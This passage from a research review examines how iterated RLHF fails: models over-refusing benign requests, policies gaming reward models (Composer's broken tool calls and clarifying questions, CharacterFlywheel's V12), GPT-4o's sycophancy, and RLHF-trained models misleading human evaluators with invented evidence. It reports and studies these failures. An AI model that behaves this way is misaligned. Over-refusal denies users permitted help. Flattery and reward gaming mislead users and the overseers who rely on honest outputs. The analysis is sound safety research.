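*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a related design, but with a stronger model as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment research experiments and also does the routine scoring, while Claude Opus 4.5 gives written feedback on a limited number of samples. The researchers compare this with training on Haiku's scores alone and with training on Opus's scores throughout, and measure how much of the gap between those two Opus's limited feedback closes. Repeating the measurement with human experts would show how many new judgements a round needs.

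The top-right cell needs a test with people too, because Xu and colleagues took their corrections from existing labels.

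## Instabilities reported during the rounds

At the end of Anthropic's project, the preference model still greatly overestimated the online policies' Elo gains, even though fresh comparisons every week should keep such a model's predictions close to people's choices.

### The gap between predicted and actual Elo scores

Bai and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring snapshots from the same training in four ways.

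| Measurement | Conversations | Basis for the Elo scores |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts, each with one new reply from the snapshot | The preference model's average score |
| Average score on live chats | Crowdworkers' chats with two snapshots at a time | The preference model's average score |
| Ranking on live chats | The same chats | Which reply the preference model scored higher |
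| Crowdworkers' preferences | The same chats | Which reply the crowdworker chose |

Each measurement differs from the one above it in only one way. Switching from held-out prompts to live chats removed much of the gap, and using rankings instead of scores made little difference.

Bai and colleagues don't explain why the snapshots looked more alike in live chats. It may be because each chat continued from the reply the crowdworker preferred, so the weaker snapshot often had several good replies from the stronger one to imitate. No snapshot had such replies to imitate on the held-out prompts.

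Some of Anthropic's remaining gap may come from converting average scores into Elo points, because even a perfect preference model would leave a gap here. Suppose a later snapshot's replies are better by 0.5 points on average, and the difference varies between pairs of replies with a standard deviation of 1.6. The average score then implies a lead of 87 Elo points. But if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the later snapshot wins only 58.5% of comparisons, a lead of 60 points. Large differences add less to a win rate than to an average score, because a reply that is two points better already wins 88% of the time and one that is three points better wins 95%.

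Poor calibration on familiar responses is a less likely cause, because preference models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident on comparisons like those in their training data. Underconfidence would make the predicted gains too small.

The researchers didn't test a remedy. They planned to train policies on several replies per conversation instead of one. This would make training more like a live chat, but another model would have to write the human's messages.

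### Too much caution

Earlier in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message. They recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues compared a policy's scores with the range of scores in the comparison data. Its replies to red-teaming prompts scored near the top of that range, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. Its replies to helpfulness prompts scored well within the range. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A policy can score well on red-teaming prompts by recognising a sensitive request and declining it, which is easier to learn than giving useful help.

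The labels made this worse because red-teamers had picked the more harmful reply. If someone asks for help taking revenge on a neighbour, a model could supply a plan, refuse flatly, or explain patiently why revenge would be a mistake. Comparing the plan with the refusal teaches the preference model that refusing is better. But if the conversation then continues from the plan, the model rarely gives a thoughtful reply, and the preference model never learns to score one highly. Bai and colleagues call the model they wanted a "hostage negotiator" and doubted that more data of the same kind would produce one.

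Having red-teamers choose the better reply should help. In early versions of the task, though, crowdworkers were sometimes confused because they had to provoke harmful behaviour but pick the least harmful reply, and they made labelling errors. The researchers planned to write clearer instructions.

In the meantime, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They say this partly solved the problem, but they give no before-and-after figures, and some of their published samples still show signs of it. The final online policy's ability to rank harmlessness comparisons correctly didn't seem to improve during training, and the researchers suspect that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason. The weekly rounds couldn't have supplied the missing examples, because they included no red-teaming.

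CharacterFlywheel (Nie and colleagues) also reports a period of excessive caution. In the paper's appendix, false refusals in internal conversations rose from 17.0% for V4 to 29.0% for V5, then fell to 23.6% for V6. They didn't return to V4's level until V10, three and a half months after V5. The team attributes the rise to over-cautious safety tuning, and the recovery to later versions that took the false refusals into account.

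The size of the later improvement is unclear because the paper's text and appendix disagree. In the text, false refusals on user traffic fall from over 20% to under 5%. In the appendix, where the user figures start at V9, the rate falls from 48.8% for V9 to 14.9% for V14, then rises to 20.4% for V15.

### Training runs that broke down

Some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs became unstable, and Bai and colleagues stopped them early. This happened in their experiments with the split static dataset, not in the weekly online rounds. Smaller policies were generally harder to stabilise, probably because nearly all the comparisons used to train the preference models were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models, and replies from much smaller models were unlike that training data.

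The team changed some settings for the online rounds, partly to improve stability. It describes its searches for good settings as rudimentary and doesn't report testing each change separately.

Asghari and colleagues compared their affirmative nudge with two other remedies for collapse, and it worked best. However, they updated a single policy continuously, so the result may not apply to projects that restart the policy every round.

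### Faults that pass through the training data

Llama 2-Chat's RLHF-V3 was better overall than earlier versions but worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta had trained it only on selected responses from RLHF-V2. *Llama 2* connects the problem with research on forgetting, in which new training overwrites an old skill. But each version started again from the base model, so V3 had no earlier chat training to overwrite. The selected responses more likely contained too few good rhymes.

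Small losses of this kind can build up. Suppose half of V1's poems rhyme properly, each new version rhymes 80% as often as its training examples, and rhyme doesn't affect the reward model's scores when it selects poems. V2 then rhymes 40% of the time and V3 32%. If V3 had trained on equal numbers of poems from V1 and V2, it would have rhymed 36% of the time. Including older responses slows the loss, and a reward model that scored rhyming poems higher could reverse it by selecting the best poems from every version.

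*Llama 2* reports that adding top-scoring responses from all earlier versions considerably improved the model and dealt with the decline, but gives no figures. It has no figure for the decline itself either, because Meta noticed it by reading the model's output. A larger and more varied set of examples might have helped for reasons unrelated to V1's rhymes.

A model can also pick up faults from old responses. CharacterFlywheel's models overused phrases such as "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", each in 3% to 4.2% of responses. Nie and colleagues suspected that the policy was copying such habits from earlier turns of the conversation, and tested this with emojis. They removed all emojis before the reward model scored each response, so using them couldn't raise the score. Even so, the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

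This result rules out direct reward for emojis as the only cause. The team concludes that a policy can pick up and amplify a habit from the conversation history. Copying explains why a policy uses emojis at all, but it doesn't fully explain why their number more than doubled during training. Perhaps the reward model gave higher scores to excited wording, and emojis tended to come with it. A run with emojis removed from the conversation histories as well would help separate these explanations. It would also help to know how much the number rises when the reward model's input includes the emojis.

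In response, the team cleaned up the supervised examples and the prompts for reinforcement learning, and repeated phrases became 60% less common in live conversations. The drop suggests that the two changes together helped, but it doesn't show whether cleaning the prompts made a difference.

Another fault made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. The team identified prompts that triggered these loops, penalised long responses, and excluded the end-of-response marker from DPO training. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, so training on their end markers could make the model less likely to stop. Together, the changes reduced loops in live traffic by 57.8%.

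OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins that lasted through several generations of models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward that encouraged a playful style for users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to favour responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other responses to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

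During training, creature words also became more common when the prompt didn't ask for a Nerdy style, by nearly the same proportion as when it did. Some responses containing these words then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's data. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the investigation found the cause. It used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against using the words to its coding tool, Codex. The post doesn't report results for a model trained entirely after the fixes.

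OpenAI doesn't say that people's choices produced the reward, so this can't be counted as a failure of human comparisons. But reused responses could spread a problem in the same way in Llama 2-Chat and CharacterFlywheel.

### V12 and the 65% limit

Meta's Llama 2 team saw no divergence between its own reward models and a more general one, and *Llama 2* conjectures that repeatedly updating the reward models helped prevent it. But updates don't always prevent overoptimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that they only reduced it in simulation. CharacterFlywheel's V12 overfitted in November 2024, after its reward models had been updated many times.

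The data in the table come from the appendix of Nie and colleagues' paper. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old version's. Changes in engagement are also percentages and were measured in tests on users.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
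| V8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.38 | +3.52 |
| V9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.73 | +1.38 |
| V10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.09 | +3.8 |
| V11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.47 | +18.2 |
| V12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| V13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.12 | +19.4 |
| V14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| V15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.41 | +5.0 |

(The paper's claim that seven of the eight versions improved both measures doesn't quite match these figures, because V8 has a small loss in breadth.)

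V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. The team takes this as a sign that the policy had learned to score highly with the reward model on one kind of conversation without getting better in general. The 95% interval for V12's change in depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%. If V12 had no effect, chance would produce a loss this large in about 2% of tests. V12 clearly did worse than the versions around it, but the evidence that it made engagement worse is only moderate.

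After V12, the team limited new versions to a win rate below 65%, but the table gives little support for that number. Three versions exceeded 65% on user traffic, and two of them, V11 and V14, had the largest gains in breadth of all eight. A strict 65% limit would have blocked both. Nie and colleagues write that V13, V14 and V15 stayed within the limit, but V14's win rate was 68.1%. Elsewhere in the paper they give the limit as 70%, which fits the eight versions better, though a single failure isn't enough to establish the win rate at which new versions become risky.

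A win rate is also a crude measure of how strongly a policy has optimized against its reward model, because a very high win rate can come from a large improvement or from a tiny change made in every reply. Suppose a new version gives the same replies as the old one, plus a flourish that raises every score by 0.01 points. It would win 100% of comparisons by reward score, even though a difference that small implies that people would prefer it only 50.25% of the time.

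The gap between the two win rates, which the team also monitors, looks like a better warning. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The paper is inconsistent about whether the team used one reward model or two, and the meaning of the gap depends on this. If one reward model scored both kinds of conversation, V12 had become worse on internal conversations even according to the reward model used to train it. If the team used two reward models with different training data, V12 may have exploited errors that only one of them made, as in Anthropic's experiment with a split dataset.

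The joint reward model, which takes both responses as input together, also failed to catch the problem. It scored V12 higher on user traffic 66.8% of the time. The team used this model partly to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without improving. Both kinds of reward model were trained on the same preference data, so they could easily have had the same flaw.

V12 may also have been trained on a different reward from other versions. Nie and colleagues cite the "failure of the V12 experiment" as one reason to keep predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that V12's reward included such predictions. If so, its failure is weaker evidence of how far a policy can safely be optimised against a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

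### Rewards from users' reactions

In two other projects, the reward that caused problems came from users' behaviour in live use, not from people comparing pairs of responses.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's assistant would give a response a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of responses received one. The researchers combined this reward with helpfulness and safety rewards from models trained on annotators' comparisons. They kept the helpfulness and safety weights at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the love reward. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, Love Reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

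Heavy optimisation for the love reward produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave Love Reactions at the end of a friendly conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate goodbyes with Love Reactions. Helpfulness and safety scores also fell as the love reward rose. Han and colleagues recommend balancing the rewards, and they prefer the smaller weight on the love reward because it reduced helpfulness only slightly.

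Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable because its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate of Love Reactions across ten earlier versions of the assistant. None of those versions had been trained directly on the love reward, so their training had not particularly encouraged them to say goodbye too often. Even if a reward model ranks such versions accurately, training a model to maximize its score can still produce unwanted behavior.

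The coding company Cursor updates its model much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. This keeps the training data close to the current policy, but the policy still learned to exploit two faults in the reward.

The first instability involved tool calls, which Cursor's model Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so a broken call never earned a negative reward. If a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, then trying earns −0.4 points on average. A broken call earns 0, so training favours it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

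Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, edits would have become much rarer. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. In both cases, newer data alone wouldn't have helped, because the rule for turning behaviour into rewards was wrong.

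### Whether the loop corrects itself

Nie and colleagues describe CharacterFlywheel as self-correcting. They argue that a version may get worse in some respect, but later versions reliably recover if the team monitors them well. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about Composer, whose attempts to cheat reveal bugs.

Some of CharacterFlywheel's figures fit this description. Badly formatted walls of text rose from 1.3% of responses for V12 to 6.8% for V13, then fell to 0.9% for V14. Instruction violations rose from 17.9% for V4 to 22.2% for V5, then fell to 13.7% for V6. But some recovery is likely even without correction, because measurements that vary by chance from version to version tend to improve after an unusually bad result.

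The paper's text describes a sharp rise in emoji use in V11 and V12, followed by a return to more suitable levels after the team adjusted its guidelines and data. The published numbers don't clearly show either change. In the appendix, the share of responses with emojis is 20.2% for V10, 15.9% for V11 and 16.7% for V12, with no figures after that. The paper also reports a 238.5% increase between V1 and V15, which would put emojis in 94% of V15's responses if measured from the appendix's figure of 27.8% for V1. The text and the appendix presumably use different measurements.

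Other declines lasted, even when developers were monitoring them. On MBPP, a test of writing short programs, CharacterFlywheel's score fell from 70.0% for V8 to 55.8% for V14. The team included general training data to protect such skills, but it cared more about engagement.

Versions usually recovered only after people decided that something was wrong and changed the data, the guidelines or the reward. Each round gave them another chance to do so. But if Love Reactions had been their only measure, they wouldn't have learned that "Bye! Sending Love!" was a fault, because the version with the larger love weight easily won that test.

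## Errors in human judgement that new labels repeat

New labels on the latest policy's responses can correct a reward model's errors in predicting what labellers prefer, but not errors in the labellers' own judgement. If labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model trained on more of their labels will predict that preference more accurately, and the next policy will be trained to satisfy it.

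In the earlier illustration with 16 responses, new labels halved the reward model's error variance and raised the winner's true quality from 1.25 to 1.44. Suppose the remaining errors are mistakes the labellers share. More comparisons from these labellers would then leave the winner's true quality at 1.44, while perfect judges would raise it to 1.77. If the same labellers also evaluated the winner, they would rate it at 2.16.

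The loop can still be useful when labellers are flawed, but their mistakes are more dangerous when they favour a feature that a policy can easily add. Suppose labellers prefer a response with an invented web link to the same response without one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. Suppose also that 2% of the first policy's responses contain such a link, and that each round starts from the previous policy and measures its KL penalty from there, with a penalty coefficient β of 1. If each round reaches the optimal policy, it multiplies the odds of a link by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Links then appear in 20% of responses after five rounds and 75% after ten. Retraining the reward model doesn't slow this down, because it already predicts the labellers' preferences accurately.

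Starting each policy from an early model, as Anthropic and both Meta teams did, stops the odds from multiplying through the parameters. They can still grow if the new policy trains on the old policy's responses.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how RLHF increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward, measured on the starting policy's responses. To a first approximation, sycophancy grows if responses that endorse the user's view have a higher average reward than the others, even if the difference is small.

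### Copied summaries and broken links

Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons throughout training, yet their summarisation policies ended up mostly copying whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

Copying does help with accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model that paraphrased more. They had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but hadn't mentioned copying. Still, this doesn't explain why labellers so strongly preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The researchers point out that labellers can work quickly if they mainly check for copying.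 They also say they failed to catch the problem because collecting labels continuously made quality control harder.

The case for a labelling error is stronger on Reddit posts than on news. Labellers preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. Stiennon and colleagues found the same preference on news with better-trained labellers, and they generally agreed with the ratings when they checked them, so the human-written news summaries apparently weren't very good. On Reddit posts, the better-trained labellers rated the copied sentences poorly. Stiennon and colleagues had filtered those posts for quality, which may account for part of the change.

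Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons. This doesn't by itself show a shared error, because two groups that each picked the better response 75% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree 62.5% of the time. A reward model trained on many comparisons can average out random mistakes, and Bai and colleagues report that their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

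Crowdworkers also often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, even though clicking a link takes only seconds. Their instructions told them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. A link makes a response look better supported, so these mistakes probably all favored responses with links rather than being random. Bai and colleagues don't say how often this happened, so it is hard to tell how much it affected their models.

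### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

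For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from different models. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task.

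| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

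The models' actual correctness barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

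Wen and colleagues trained each policy against a fixed reward, so they didn't test whether fresh labels would help. But these evaluators would have approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers to the questions, and a reward model retrained on their labels would have learned the same mistakes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with that paper's training setup. The code truncated each story to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward arguments only for sounding right. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

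Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in another version of it, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that shortened inputs are common where computation is limited, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long text. They still say that the deception was unintended.

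The criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and because they used no human evaluators, they can't say whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. The original figures still illustrate what can happen when persuasive wrong answers earn the same reward as right ones. A well-run project could face the same problem if its tasks became too long or difficult for labellers to check.

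### How much labellers favour agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade whether the chosen replies in Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons were more agreeable than the rejected ones. The chosen reply was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset labelled by people in five countries.

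Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, and in Anthropic's data the gap in favour of replies that agreed more was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning that annotators slightly favoured replies that agreed less.

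These results are evidence against the idea that people generally reward flattery. They also suggest that the size of the problem depends on who is judging and what a project asks them to judge, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a reward model to associate agreement with reward. The policy might then learn to agree with false claims too, even though the labellers had judged correctly.

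### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving human approval was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

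A user who gives a thumbs-up chooses when to rate and rates one response, usually without an alternative or any guidelines, whereas instructed annotators compare pairs of responses. The episode therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic's or Meta's comparisons would have caused the same failure. It does show how adding a measure of approval can change a model in ways its developer doesn't want. OpenAI can't say how much the ratings contributed, because it made several changes at once.

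OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and its small A/B test suggested users liked the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward.

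The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had responded to the model's behaviour by changing its system prompt, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first.

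In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it focused too much on short-term feedback and that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might catch flattery that users tire of, but a user could be satisfied for months with a model that keeps confirming a false belief.

### User signals and engagement in CharacterFlywheel

Nie and colleagues used predictions of user behaviour only in rejection sampling, citing the GPT-4o episode and V12's failure. Early results had been encouraging, because predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chats agreed well with their main reward model. But the predictions favoured friendly endings over clarifying questions, and they had other biases too.

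The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between topics such as romantic role-play and image requests, and a model could exploit this by recognising the topic. The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat.

Suppose 90% of ratings in romantic chats are positive, compared with 50% for image requests, and the two topics receive equally many ratings. A model that recognises only the topic can then predict 70% of ratings correctly without learning anything about reply quality. Algorithms such as GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so a bonus for the topic cancels out. A bonus for saying goodbye can still affect training, because the policy controls whether a response includes a goodbye.

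The main reward model had its own potential problem, because annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were.

Suppose a user complains unfairly about a friend, and one reply warmly takes the user's side while another asks what the friend might have been thinking. An annotator who is asked which reply is more engaging may be right to choose the first. In that case, more careful annotators would only make the reward model better at predicting engagement. A team that also cares about honesty or the user's interests has to ask annotators about those separately.

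Nie and colleagues tracked tone separately from refusals, stock phrases and character instructions. Positive sentiment rose from about 45% of responses to 60% over the project, while preachy responses fell from about 25% to under 18%. Users may well have found the later versions more pleasant, but the same changes could appear if a model became less willing to say unwelcome things. Neither measure distinguishes a more pleasant tone from this reluctance. A test like Bhattacharjee and colleagues', which first records whether a user's claim deserves agreement, would be more informative.

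### Training and adding labellers

After the problems with copied summaries, OpenAI worked much more closely with labellers on its next summarisation project. Stiennon and colleagues gave them detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and regularly commented on their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other (77% and 73% of the time on a subset of comparisons, a difference within the margin of error).

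This is good evidence that training labelers can fix a misunderstanding about the task. The new project's policies also copied less, but better labels may not be the only reason. The policies started from a model trained on human-written summaries, and in the earlier project a similar starting point had reduced copying of whole sentences from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts. Training labelers to agree with the researchers doesn't prevent mistakes that the researchers would make too.

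Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are independent and most of them are right. If each of three independent reviewers is right 70% of the time, a majority will be right 78% of the time. But if each has a 70% chance of approving a particular wrong answer, a majority will approve it 78% of the time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved wrong answers 70% of the time on average after the model was trained with the Chatbot Arena reward. In CharacterFlywheel's three-annotator experiment, unanimous labels were a more reliable measure of what people found engaging, but annotators can also agree on a reply that is false.

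### Experts and help from models

Experts can catch mistakes that ordinary labellers miss, as some of OpenAI's testers partly did with GPT-4o. Their advantage depends on knowing something the model doesn't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than the people or the model alone. They found that much of the benefit could come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy helps less as models learn more.

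Recchia and colleagues tested people on difficult questions outside their expertise, using a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model. With or without this guidance, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

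This result is discouraging for labelling projects, where people often have less time and cannot know which responses contain mistakes. Arguments for both sides may still help if a team can use them on the responses most likely to be wrong.

Written critiques have done better in some tests. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an earlier study in which model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged a model's answers to mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. The model was right 46% of the time, people who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who judged critiques of those answers were right 56% of the time.

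Despite these gains, the judges in the last group were still wrong 44% of the time. Judging critiques can also be slow. It took more than 15 minutes on an English test in the same study, compared with about 4 minutes to read a passage and compare two summaries in OpenAI's book project. Neither result shows whether critiques would keep helping after several rounds of training, when a policy might have learned to write answers with flaws that the critiques also miss.

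Replacing human judges with a language model brings a similar risk, because someone still has to decide what it should reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

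A team can catch some errors without relying on human approval. For example, a program can check whether a link works before a labeller sees it. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. But this training requires known correct answers, and developers often use human comparisons because they don't have them.
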